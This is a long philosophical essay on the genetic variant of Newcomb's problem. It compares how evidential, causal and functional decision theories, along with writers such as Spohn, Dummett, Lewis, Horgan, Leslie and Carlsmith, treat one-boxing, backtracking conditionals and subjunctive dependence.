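EDT uses the numbers in the upper row, and the version of CDT that Vassend adopts uses those in the lower one. Someone who one-boxes because of the upper row need not think that the choice affects the gene. The direction of the arrows makes no difference to their calculation, because we could redraw the graph with an arrow from choice to gene, adjust the figures attached to it, and get the same conditional probabilities. A commenter in the thread, who came from applied decision analysis, compared the arrows of a purely probabilistic graph to the top and bottom of a map, which is still correct when turned upside down. In a causal graph the direction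 does matter, because reversing an arrow changes which variable is shown as the cause.

So step 4 of the objection is unfair to at least some one-boxers. They can agree that the gene causes the choice and not the reverse, and still infer from the choice which gene they have. They reject the assumption that only an act's effects can count in its favour. Without step 4, all that remains of the objection is CDT's own reasoning that one-boxing has no effect on the gene and is therefore not worth giving up $1,000 for.

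*Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* defends one-boxing differently. Only one of a chooser's options will happen, so we have to imagine the others, and nothing requires an imagined option to have the same past as the real one. The post argues that if we want a consistent story, the most natural way to construct it is to adjust the past. This makes sense of one-boxing without backward causation, but it applies as readily to the gene as to the prediction, because if consistency matters most, we would also imagine the one-boxer with different DNA.

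The graph does not determine whether a decision should count as an intervention. An experimenter who forces someone's choice acts from outside the system the graph describes, whereas the chooser's own decision is supposed to come partly from the gene. A defender of EDT can say that cutting the arrow from the gene to the decision ignores something the chooser knows. A follower of CDT will answer that deliberation is meant to compare what each act would bring about, and that no act could bring about the chooser's own ancestry.

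Vassend offers an argument for the causal side that involves no genes or predictors. Suppose your computer usually works but sometimes freezes, you know nothing about repairing it, and there is no repair shop nearby. Leaving it alone seems to have no effect on its chance of working, while tinkering with it seems to lower that chance. Vassend argues that EDT cannot accept both claims. If you might do either, the overall chance that the computer works is an average over the two options, so it is lower than the chance if you leave the computer alone. EDT therefore treats doing nothing as an improvement. The intervention-based theory avoids this by comparing each act with the undisturbed system. Both theories could still tell you to leave the computer alone, so the example is about whether EDT gives the right reasons. It does not show that EDT chooses wrongly about the gene.

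### Spohn's case for one-boxing within CDT

The graph so far has a single variable for the choice. One commenter proposed adding a separate "decision" between the gene and the act, and then asking whether the decision has its own arrow to the outcome. It usually does in Newcomb's problem but not in the smoking case. The commenter concluded that one should smoke but take one box if the decision is at least partly independent of the gene.

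*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) works out a similar idea in detail. Wolfgang Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976. He used to explain why two-boxers end up poorer by giving their usual answer, that they can't help it if irrationality is rewarded, but he came to find this self-pitying and wrong. He now argues that followers of CDT should one-box, and that this requires no backward causation.

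His main example is the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the reward doesn't depend on whether you drink. By noon the scan will be over, so you will have no reason to drink. If you can foresee this, it seems impossible to form the intention.

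Spohn's solution is to distinguish the act of drinking from the decision situation that produces it, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead to an intention. Ordinary decision graphs leave out the decision situation, and he calls graphs that include it "reflexive". If you really make up your mind before midnight, that one decision causes both the scanner's verdict and the drinking. The $10,000 is worth more to you than a few bad hours, so the best decision is to drink, and at noon you drink without reconsidering. If we remove the decision from the graph, the drinking and the verdict are still correlated, as though an arrow ran backwards from the drinking to the verdict. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow" and explains it as what remains of a hidden common cause.

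Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. In one possible graph, some unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the act. Given that graph, he agrees that one should take both boxes. Here he follows Ellery Eells, who argued that people who know their own decision situation learn nothing more from the act. In the graph that Spohn prefers, the decision situation itself causes both the act and the prediction. Deciding to one-box then helps produce the million by an ordinary causal route, and CDT recommends it.

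Spohn draws the same contrast with smoking. In the familiar case, where a gene causes the cancer, he would not advise a carrier to abstain. But if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, other than through smoking, a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke.

In the genetic Newcomb problem, the gene comes before the decision situation, and no arrow runs from the decision to the opaque box. Spohn's reasoning therefore supports taking both boxes there, but one box in the original problem. The two problems differ in whether the decision, as opposed to the act, is among the causes of the money. This is the further difference that the reversal objection lacked, and it requires only forward causation.

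The main difficulty is the timing of the decision. In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for an early decision. In Newcomb's problem, the player may hear about the boxes only after the forecast, and a decision made then comes too late to affect it. Spohn replies that the player may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberation uncovers this commitment. He compares this commitment to a belief one has never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that this may be the weak point in his account of Newcomb's problem, but insists it is the only one.

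It is a serious weakness for someone who wants advice. A commitment that a person discovers in front of the boxes is another fact about their makeup, fixed before they began to deliberate. If they discover that they had no such commitment, their decision can affect what they take but not the prediction, and Spohn's own treatment of late decisions would then favour taking both boxes. His account also fits Nozick's stipulation only if the early commitment is different from what the player "actually decides", but Spohn needs them to be the same decision. Even an early commitment would not help with the gene, because the gene would still precede a commitment to one-boxing held since childhood.

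## Can someone have power over a past fact without causing it?

Spohn's defence of one-boxing relies only on ordinary causes, so it does not extend to the gene case. Other philosophers have looked for a relation stronger than implication but weaker than causation. It would have to give a chooser a reason to act even though the act causes nothing in the past. If such a relation exists, one-boxers can agree that nobody causes their own ancestry and still take one box.

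A person can have power over some past facts without causing them. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines that today is his only chance to visit the zoo. If he goes, it will have been true a year ago that he was one year away from going. His visit settles a fact about last year without causing anything to happen then. But this fact is about last year mainly in its grammar, since today's visit is part of it. A gene was complete before the choice, so claiming power over it is a much stronger claim.

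### The chief who keeps dancing

Michael Dummett's 1964 paper *Bringing About the Past* describes a tribe that sends its young men on a lion hunt to prove their courage. They travel for two days, hunt for two and travel back for two, and observers then tell the chief how the young men behaved. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, including the last two, when the hunt is already over.

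Someone might tell the chief that the young men either have been brave or have not, so his dancing is now either unnecessary or useless. Dummett thought this argument proved too much. During the bombing of London, people similarly reasoned that a bomb would either kill them or not, so there was no point in taking precautions. If the argument is bad when applied to the future, it needs further support to work for the past.

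A better challenge is to ask the chief to dance after he has heard that the young men were cowards. There are three possible results:

- He dances, and the report was true. If this keeps happening, dancing does not go with bravery.
- He tries to dance and fails, perhaps because his legs give way. If this keeps happening, he cannot dance whenever he chooses.
- He dances, and then learns that the report was false. If this keeps happening, he cannot find out about the hunt independently of whether he is going to dance.

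The chief therefore cannot hold all three of these beliefs: that his dancing goes with earlier bravery, that he can dance or not as he chooses, and that he can find out what happened on the hunt whatever he intends to do. He needs the first to have a reason to dance, so to keep dancing for the sake of a past hunt, he must give up one of the other two. If he gave up the belief that he can dance at will, he would have nothing to decide, so he must give up the belief that he can find out what happened whatever he intends. Dummett did not think this would be incoherent, although it is very far from how people normally think about the past.

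Suppose the chooser in the genetic problem can read a laboratory report before choosing, and it says she has the two-boxing gene. If carriers who have read their reports can take one box and often do, the choice is no longer a sign of the gene among people who have looked. If they can't take one box, it was never an option for them. The only other possibility is that the laboratory is always wrong when it reports the gene in someone who is about to one-box, which nobody who trusts DNA tests would believe. The chooser in the original story has not looked, but the argument still applies because the chief has to believe that he *could not* find out independently, and a gene is easy to test for. By Dummett's test, then, one-boxing cannot be a means of having lacked the gene.

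The test is harder to apply to a forecast, because reading a forecast can change the choice it predicts. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player looks into the opaque box before choosing. Some players might be "defiers", who take both boxes if the million is there and leave the $1,000 behind if it isn't. No forecast about a defier can be right, so Viger and colleagues regard this version as inconsistent with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. A defier can't make a DNA test wrong in this way, because the test measures what is in the person's cells and doesn't predict what the person will do.

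Dummett nevertheless favoured taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Viger and colleagues quote him writing in 1993 that, before choosing, he would be a fool to ignore the high probability of getting only $1,000 if he took both. This reason is about probability, so it applies equally to someone who has not yet read their DNA report, but it gives that person no power over the gene.

### Two senses of "able"

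David Lewis's *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981) is about free will, but its main distinction also applies to genes. Lewis was replying to the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the remote past together imply everything that anyone does. Van Inwagen argued that nobody has power over either, so nobody could ever have acted differently.

Lewis replied that a person who kept a hand down could have raised it. He accepted that, in that case, something would have broken a law. His opponent then accuses him of claiming a marvellous power over nature. Uzquiano, in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?*, a set of course notes, restates Lewis's answer as a distinction between a weak and a strong thesis. Each has a counterpart for the gene:

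| | Laws of nature | Two-boxing gene |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | I can do something such that, if I did it, a law would have been broken | I can do something such that, if I did it, I would have lacked the gene |
| Strong | I can break a law | I can make myself lack the gene |

Lewis accepted the weak thesis about laws and rejected the strong one. The event that broke the law would have come shortly before the hand went up, and raising the hand would not have caused it. He therefore denied that if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. Pruss (2010) states this principle in general terms in *Lewis on what we can do*. Without it, a one-boxer cannot infer power over DNA from "if I took one box, I would lack the gene", or power over the million from the matching conditional in the original problem.

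Lewis would not have granted even the weak claim about the gene. On his account of conditionals, if a carrier who took both boxes had taken one, her past would have been the same until just before the choice, when a "tiny miracle" would have stopped the gene from having its usual effect. She would still have been a carrier and would have opened an empty box. But Gallow (2022) points out in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* that under determinism, standard theories cannot keep both the laws and the initial conditions the same in the imagined case, although both seem to be beyond the chooser's influence. Someone who wants to avoid miracles could say instead that the carrier's DNA would have been different, which would support the weak claim but still not the strong one.

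Beebee, in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, objects that Lewis's own view of laws leaves him unable to rule out that people can perform miracles. Lewis took the laws to be the best summary of everything that happens, including what people do, so one can see how a person's actions might help determine them. The objection is much weaker for a gene, since a carrier's DNA does not summarize anything and would be the same if she never reached the boxes.

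Lewis's distinction shows that a chooser can lack power over a fact that would have been different if they had acted differently. It leaves open whether the chooser should care about lacking that power. A one-boxer can say that power in the weak sense is all they want, because they would be happy to end up richer whether or not they had made the money appear. They then need to defend the claim that they would be richer if they took one box.

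### Horgan and the backtracking "if"

Terence Horgan defended the idea of noncausal power over the past in a 1981 paper on counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem. He used backtracking conditionals, in which something earlier would have been different if someone had acted differently. David Lewis had allowed that such conditionals make sense in special contexts, and Horgan argued that Newcomb's problem is one of those contexts.

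Suppose a player took one box and found the million. To work out what she would have got by taking both, we have to imagine a case in which she takes both but which is otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. The answer depends on which similarity matters most.

| What we keep the same | What would have happened | Her winnings |
|---|---|---|
| The past, including the forecast | The forecast would have been wrong | $1,001,000 |
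| The accuracy of the forecast | The predictor would have foreseen both boxes | $1,000 |

The upper row is Lewis's standard reading, and the lower row is the backtracking reading. Horgan, whom Viger and colleagues quote, says that on the backtracking reading, keeping the predictor right matters more for similarity than keeping as much of the past as possible.

Horgan thought his case was clearest when the chooser is certain that the forecast is right. He agreed that the contents of the box do not depend causally on the act, but claimed that in that case they depend on it *logically*, and that this dependence is at least as important as the causal independence that two-boxers emphasise. If the forecast matches the act and the predictor follows the rule for filling the box, one-boxing implies that the million is there.

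This argument applies unchanged to the gene. Horgan's logical dependence is the implication that the thread's commenters had discussed, plus a claim about how much weight it deserves. It holds equally for copies, forecasts and genes, because it doesn't depend on how the match came about. If the match is less than certain, the logical dependence disappears in all three cases, and Horgan has to rely on the backtracking reading alone.

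Dorst shows that CDT's recommendation can depend on that reading. He supposes that the predictor is right in all the nearby possible situations as well as in the actual one. Then "if I took one box, the million would be there" is true, and so is "if I took both, it would not". With these conditionals in Gibbard and Harper's formula for CDT, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so the formula recommends one box even though it was designed to support two-boxing. The same happens with a gene if the match between gene and choice holds in all nearby situations. Dorst concludes that followers of CDT must either accept something much closer to EDT or stop defining their theory by such conditionals.

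Gibbard and Harper avoid the result by ruling out the backtracking reading. Before the choice, a player might think "if I were to one-box, the predictor would have predicted it" and "if I were to two-box, the predictor would have predicted it". *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that, on Gibbard and Harper's view, one of these must be false even if the predictor never makes a mistake, and doubts that English speakers use such sentences this way.

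Even if backtracking conditionals are sometimes true in English, causal theorists can say that they are the wrong guide to choice. If a tree had one more ring, it would be a year older, but that is no reason to carve a ring into it. The philosopher John Martin Fischer argued that a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can accept the backtracking conditionals and keep the dominance argument, because people choose among ways of continuing the actual past. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, calls this argument ingenious but thinks it fails. According to Carlson, the usual view is that taking one box is rational if the forecast really does depend on the choice in this backtracking sense.

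The smoking case makes Fischer's position more attractive. "If I gave up smoking, I would turn out not to have had the lesion" is as good a backtracking conditional as any about the predictor. Yet many people who one-box would ignore it when deciding whether to smoke, so they can't defend one-boxing by saying that backtracking conditionals guide choice in general.

Viger and colleagues try to explain why these conditionals matter specifically in Newcomb's problem. They ask what Lewis's tiny miracle would do to a committed one-boxer. If it turned her into a two-boxer without affecting the forecast, the predictor would be wrong, which contradicts the stipulated success rate. If it changed the forecast too, the opaque box would be empty. The first half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks, since a predictor who is right 99% of the time can be wrong about one imagined player. Viger and colleagues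 also say the miracle would make her choice irrational, because the choice would not fit the rest of her psychology.

Viger and colleagues compare the player's decision to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, but golfers who plan to stop after hitting the ball, perhaps to spare a sore shoulder, hit it badly because the swing is a single movement. They likewise treat the player's interview with the predictor and her later choice as parts of one decision process. A friend who took her place at the last minute, without an interview, should take both boxes.

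A gene is hard to fit into this account. The DNA test examines something that existed before the player had any beliefs or plans, so it can't detect the early stages of her decision. Viger and colleagues do allow that a forecast made in the remote past could trace a causal chain that ends in the decision. But this would extend to the gene only if it shaped the player's reasoning so thoroughly that a carrier could not take one box without contradicting her own character. If the gene merely inclines her towards the extra $1,000, she could take one box after careful thought and remain coherent.

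### Horgan's arguments from power

Horgan later dropped the conditionals. According to *against newcomb*, he relied instead on "act-independent knowledge", meaning what a chooser knows without evidence about which act they will perform. If the predictor is certain to be right, the chooser has act-independent knowledge that the forecast will match the act. Horgan gave two arguments about what the chooser then has the power to do.

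The one-boxer holds the accuracy of the forecast fixed, reasoning that nobody can make the forecast wrong but that either choice is possible. So the chooser has the power to get $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,000 by taking both, but not to get any other amount. The two-boxer holds the contents of the box fixed and restates the dominance argument in terms of power. Whether the box is full or empty, the chooser has the power to get $1,000 more by taking both. Horgan could not show that only the one-boxer was rational, and he ended up calling the problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason", in which two genuine principles of rationality conflict.

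*against newcomb* objects that nobody can have the knowledge Horgan needs. It argues that to know an act will match a forecast, one must either know both or know of a mechanism that links them, and that such a mechanism would leave nothing to decide. The first part of this argument is too strict, since a person can know that two sealed envelopes contain the same letter without having read either copy. The second part assumes that a choice cannot be both predictable and free, which most of the writers discussed here would deny.

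For the gene, the one-boxer's argument needs three claims to be compatible:

- The chooser can take either option.
- The chooser cannot break the match between gene and choice.
- The chooser cannot affect which gene they have.

The three claims cannot all be true of a carrier. If she took one box, either the match would fail or her DNA would be different. Most people are surest of the third claim, and the first is part of what makes this a decision. That leaves the second, which is easy to give up in Lewis's weak sense, where a carrier can do something such that, if she did it, the correlation would have an exception. Horgan's argument is more persuasive with a perfect predictor because it is hard to imagine doing something it didn't predict, but the reasoning is the same.

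### Leslie's double

John Leslie tried to identify a kind of control that people have over their copies but not over their genes. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (*Mind*, 1991), he imagines walking up to what looks like a giant mirror and touching flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and the figure in front of him is his exact double. If he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one too, and two birds die.

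Leslie does not cause his double's throw. If he sees a snake approaching his double, he becomes afraid of the snake that must be approaching him. Each of them runs because of his own fear, but Leslie can *ensure* that the double runs by choosing to run himself. He insists that this is more than having evidence of what the double does, because if he threw a stone, the double would throw one too. He calls this kind of ensuring "quasi-causing". Unlike causing, it works in both directions, so the double also quasi-causes Leslie's throw.

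Quasi-causation can also work backwards in time. Leslie imagines a predictor, Professor Laplace, who has been right about him 20,000 times in a row, even when he chose at the last moment and as randomly as he could. The professor might have a computer model of Leslie that runs faster than he does. Taking both boxes would then quasi-cause the model to have taken both, and the model's choice would cause the professor, in the ordinary way, to leave the box empty. Leslie concludes that he should take only one box. He thinks the same about much cruder models, and says he would do so even if the predictions were only 60% reliable.

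Leslie accepts that shared genes can make two people act alike, and that each then quasi-causes the other's behaviour, at least imperfectly. But he denies that anyone's behaviour quasi-causes the genes behind it. If a gene for a terrible disease also made people smoke, a smoker would not quasi-cause an identical twin to develop the disease by smoking. Leslie's principles therefore recommend taking both boxes in the genetic problem. They also seem to recommend taking both boxes in the original problem whenever the predictor reads a disposition or a brain state and does not model the choice, since the disposition is one of the causes of the behaviour rather than a replica of it.

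This boundary leads to an odd result when we compare two versions of the problem. Both use the odds from the group of 1,000, where half carried the two-boxing gene and nine in ten people chose in line with whether they had it. In one version, Omega tests the chooser's DNA. In the other, Omega fills the box only if the chooser's identical twin took one box yesterday. The twins share the gene but otherwise choose independently.

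| What Omega checks | Chance of a full box if you take one | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both | Leslie's principles favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your DNA | 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | Both boxes |
| Your twin's choice | 82% | $820,000 | $181,000 | One box |

The twin's choice is a less accurate guide to yours than the gene is, yet Leslie's principles favour one-boxing only when the money depends on the twin's choice. The twins' choices are connected only through their shared gene. If your choice has no bearing on the gene, it is hard to see how it could bear on what the gene led your twin to do. Leslie could reply that quasi-causing relates one piece of behaviour to another and is not meant to pass through their causes. But that reply restates his distinction without explaining why it should matter to someone choosing for the money.

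The exact double is a stronger case because the symmetry of the universe is supposed to hold whatever Leslie does. Logical decision theorists apply a related idea, "subjunctive dependence", to copies that run the same computation.

### Twins who cannot differ

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued from a similar case that CDT is wrong. The agent in his case is a deterministic computer program. Someone makes a perfect copy of it, puts the two far apart and gives them identical inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money. They are so far apart that light from one could not reach the other before it chooses, so neither can causally affect the other's choice.

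CDT recommends taking the $1,000. Carlsmith finds this crazy, because the two programs will do the same thing, so either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. If one program wants words to appear on the other's whiteboard, it only has to write them on its own. CDT also uses expected payoffs that the program should not believe. If the program starts out 99% sure that its copy will take the $1,000, CDT values sending the $1,000,000 at $10,000, although a program that sends it can be certain of receiving $1,000,000.

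Carlsmith extends this control to the past. Suppose the copying took place on Monday and the programs choose on Friday. Monday's code and inputs imply Friday's choice, so Van Inwagen would conclude that the program isn't free. Carlsmith accepts compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier events determine it, and concludes that the program has some control over what was true on Monday. It can't change Monday from one state to another. But its choice on Friday settles what Monday's state was going to lead to, and anyone could check this by running an untouched backup from Monday.

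This can be read modestly or ambitiously. On the modest reading, the program controls what a given state leads to without changing the state itself. Likewise, a person who takes one box settles what their genome, upbringing and circumstances have led to. This resembles Dorst's fact about the zoo, and it gives nobody control over which genes they have. On the ambitious reading, the program also controls which state it was in on Monday, because only one of its options is compatible with each possible state. That control would extend to any gene that strictly determined the choice, and to everything else in the past that the choice implied. The whiteboards don't support the ambitious reading. They show that the outputs of two copies of a program vary together, which two-boxers can accept while denying that either copy chose the code. Some recent theories of choice under determinism, such as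 Kment's in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, are attempts to keep what is right on both sides.

Carlsmith offers a further test that separates genes from many forecasts. In it, you practise Newcomb's problem with play money as often as you like. You take one box, then both, then reach for one and grab the other at the last second, and the predictor is right every time. After enough practice, you would feel that you could decide what the box contained. Leslie's 20,000 trials with Professor Laplace produce the same feeling.

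A DNA test cannot predict choices that vary from trial to trial, because the chooser's genes stay the same. Omega would therefore fill the box every time or leave it empty every time. If Leslie took one box in 10,000 trials and both in the other 10,000, his gene would match his choice exactly half the time. Carlsmith notices a similar problem with the smoking lesion. Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, and that someone could be born again and again and refuse to smoke in each life. If the correlation held, this person would never have the lesion and would seem to control how common it was. Carlsmith suggests that the correlation would probably break down.

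A predictor who made one forecast from a personality test and used it for every trial would fail in the same way as the gene. The practice runs therefore distinguish facts that vary with each choice from facts that reflect a person's general tendency, and in some versions of Newcomb's problem the prediction is the second kind, like the gene. Carlsmith admits that his intuition weakens when a correlation survives only under certain conditions, but he still thinks that what matters in the end is how strong the correlation is when real money is at stake. If carriers of the gene reliably took both boxes whenever a real million was involved, that could be a reason to one-box, but the reason would come from EDT, not from the feeling of deciding what the box contained.

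## What do logical decision theories mean by logical influence?

In Leslie's example of a double and Carlsmith's of a copied program, two agents act alike without causally affecting each other. Logical decision theories are meant to explain why this agreement should matter to a chooser when a shared gene should not. These theories include timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* states the principle behind them: "Choose as if controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm." The algorithm, or decision procedure, is whatever turns a chooser's beliefs and goals into an action. On this view, a chooser has logical influence over anything that the output of their procedure settles, even if it happened earlier.

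### Two calculators

Yudkowsky explains the idea with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment. They are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor, and know they work, but you have not done the multiplication yourself. Someone trustworthy tells you the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168.

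You would presumably give each answer a 50% chance. But the two screens are not independent, because once you see one, you know what is on the other. If they were independent, there would be a 25% chance of seeing 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune.

A match like this usually has a common cause. Once you know everything about that cause, you can't learn anything more about one effect from another, which is known as "screening off". In the genetic problem, once you know whether someone has the gene, you learn nothing more about the opaque box from their choice. The calculators may well have come from the same factory, but you already know everything physical about both machines and can still learn about one screen from the other. This is because both screens depend on a mathematical fact you don't know, that 678 × 987 = 669,186.

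Someone who knew every logical consequence of their beliefs would learn nothing from either screen. Yudkowsky accepts this. He argues that our uncertainty about a calculation behaves like our uncertainty about a cause, so a graph of what we believe should include the calculation. He does not claim that a multiplication exists somewhere in space and physically causes the digits to appear.

### A node for the decision procedure

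TDT therefore adds a node to the causal graph for the output of the chooser's own procedure. Yudkowsky's example is Andy, a mind running on a computer. At 7 a.m. experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings, offer the copy the two boxes, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the copy takes one. At 8 a.m. Andy makes his own choice, after hearing the same recorded instructions. TDT works through the problem like this:

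1. Draw arrows from the output of Andy's procedure to the copy's choice and to Andy's choice.
2. Draw an arrow from the copy's choice to the contents of the opaque box.
3. Set the output to "one box". The copy takes one box, the experimenters fill it, and Andy gets $1,000,000.
4. Set the output to "both boxes". The copy takes both, the opaque box stays empty, and Andy gets $1,000.
5. Choose the output that pays more, which is one box.

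Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates one-boxing by changing only Andy's choice at 8 a.m. This may require imagining that Andy takes one box after his copy, running the same computation on the same inputs, took both. Yudkowsky compares this to imagining that 678 × 987 has one answer in Mongolia and another on Neptune.

A predictor might not need to run a copy. Yudkowsky recalls the story of the schoolboy Gauss, whose teacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss knew the answer was 5,050 without adding them one at a time. A clever predictor could likewise use a shorter route to find out what Andy's procedure will output. If this method is reliable but imperfect, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it.

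### The rule of functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a more general rule:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V given do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | One of the available actions |
| P | The chooser's probabilities, including probabilities for what various calculations will output |
| G | A graph of what depends on what, including dependence on calculations |
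| x | What the chooser has observed |
| V | The value of the outcome, here in dollars |
| E | The expected value, which is an average weighted by probability |
| do(…) | Set a variable to a given value, then update only what lies downstream of it in G |
| FDT(P, G, x), on the left | The action that the rule selects |
| FDT(P, G, x), inside do(…) | A variable in the chooser's model for the output of this same procedure |

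The rule refers to itself, but this isn't a problem, because a chooser can use a variable for the output of a calculation before knowing its value, just as you can write "the product of 678 and 987" before working it out.

In the same notation, CDT maximises E(V given do(ACT = a), OBS = x), where ACT is the physical act and OBS is what the chooser has observed. Unlike FDT, which intervenes on the procedure's output, CDT intervenes on the act.

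CDT and FDT also treat an observation x differently. CDT updates its probabilities on x, whereas FDT uses x to pick out which output to set. Suppose the opaque box becomes transparent, and the predictor fills it only after forecasting that the chooser, on seeing it full, would take it alone. Suppose also that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that the chooser would take both boxes if the million were missing. A procedure that takes one box on seeing the million then earns $990,010 on average, while one that takes both earns $11,000. FDT therefore has the surprising consequence that someone who can see the million should leave the extra $1,000.

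### Dependence without implication

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation behind their rule "subjunctive dependence". When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. If the systems are two calculators, then strictly each depends on the function and neither depends on the other. They might have no relevant cause in common, for example if they were built at opposite ends of the universe by humans and aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently.

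Yudkowsky and Soares treat ordinary causal dependence as a special case. For example, a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator displays would write something different if the calculator displayed something different.

Correlation is not enough for logical influence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

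Implication isn't enough either, as a case that Soares devised with Fallenstein shows. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor then sends her a letter. It sends this letter only if either the house has no termites and she will pay it $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying implies that there are no termites. EDT therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and recommends paying.

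FDT recommends refusing. Her response to the letter affects whether the predictor sends it, because the predictor works out that response in advance, but it doesn't affect whether she has termites. If the prior chance of termites is 1%, a homeowner who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one who would refuse loses $10,000. The homeowner who would refuse gets the letter only when she has termites, but she doesn't have termites any more often than the one who would pay.

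| Fact that goes with the act | Does the act imply it? | Is the act evidence for it? | Does it depend on the procedure's output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy makes the same choice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A predictor who models the chooser, and is right 99% of the time, foresaw the act | No | Yes | Yes |
| The house has no termites, once the letter has arrived | Yes | Yes | No |
| The chooser lacks a gene that perfectly matches the choice | Yes | Yes | No, if the gene merely causes the choice |

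As the forecast in the table shows, dependence remains despite small errors. A cosmic ray might make one calculator show the wrong digit, but the other calculator is still a good predictor of what the first will show.

### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett traces the disagreement between EDT, CDT and FDT to the question of which facts a chooser should hold fixed when comparing acts. Under EDT, everything correlated with the act can vary. Under CDT, only the act's effects can vary, and under FDT, whatever depends on the output of the decision procedure can vary.

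In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of the chooser's procedure, so the forecast varies with the procedure's output. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the output "one box" has an expected value of $990,000 and the output "both boxes" has an expected value of $11,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives the same figures, but reaches them by treating the act as evidence of the forecast.

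Someone who is sure that they follow FDT will be 99% confident that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this person should still leave the extra $1,000, because taking both boxes would require the procedure to have a different output, and the predictor would probably have foreseen that too. They add that this reasoning does not require any signal to travel back in time.

Their version of the smoking lesion uses matching stakes. The lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without it get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. The cancer does not develop by working out what anyone will decide, so FDT holds the chance of having the lesion fixed. If that chance is 50%:

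- Refrain: 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,000
- Smoke: the same, plus $1,000 = $501,000

A lesion that changes what people like also changes their decision procedure, which this simple sum leaves out. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe two procedures, one for people with the lesion and one for people without it. The chooser doesn't know which one she is running. If she has the lesion, setting the output of the first procedure to "smoke" changes what she does. If she doesn't, she runs the second procedure and the setting makes no difference to her. Neither procedure's output determines who has the lesion. The advantage of smoking is therefore $1,000 multiplied by the chance that she has the lesion, or $500 here, which is smaller than in the simple sum but still favours smoking.

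Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the smoking lesion problem is contrived, since it asks people to choose without knowing their own desires. They also call it unfair to EDT, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. They recommend that philosophers stop using the problem.

### The genetic problem

In Caspar42's version, the money depends on a gene, and the gene does not depend on the output of anyone's decision procedure. If half of all people carry the gene, FDT values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000, as CDT does. These values would be the same even if the gene correlated perfectly with the choice, because FDT does not use implication to evaluate choices.

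It may seem odd to hold the gene fixed if it controls how people decide. Yudkowsky's treatment of the chewing-gum case helps here. He imagines that carriers of CGTA run one procedure and everyone else runs another. Applied to the boxes, this gives:

| | Procedure outputs one box | Procedure outputs both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers' procedure | Every carrier gets $0 | Every carrier gets $1,000 |
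| Non-carriers' procedure | Every non-carrier gets $1,000,000 | Every non-carrier gets $1,001,000 |

Carriers of the gene all run the same decision procedure, so if it output one box, they would all take one box and find it empty. One-boxing would then no longer be a sign of lacking the gene. A carrier who thinks, "If I took one box, I would probably lack the gene," is imagining that her own output changes while other carriers still take both boxes.

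FDT would recommend taking one box if the gene had a different history. Suppose a designer had modelled how each embryo would later reason about the boxes, and inserted the gene only where the model predicted taking both. The gene would then depend on the procedure's output in the same way as a forecast does. If the model was right 90% of the time, FDT would value taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. The chooser's DNA would still have been fixed since before birth, so the change in FDT's recommendation doesn't depend on when the gene was fixed.

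Caspar42 expected TDT to recommend taking both boxes in the genetic problem as originally described, though some commenters disagreed. On the reading given here, TDT and FDT support the choices of the commenter who would smoke, take both boxes when the money depends on a gene, and take one box in the original problem.

Another argument for treating the two problems differently starts from a complaint that Arbital and Carlsmith both make about CDT, that its expected payoff for an act can be wrong when the agent actually performs that act. If two-thirds of people take one box, an undecided follower of CDT may use two-thirds as the probability that the box is full. She then values taking both boxes at about $667,667, takes both, and receives $1,000.

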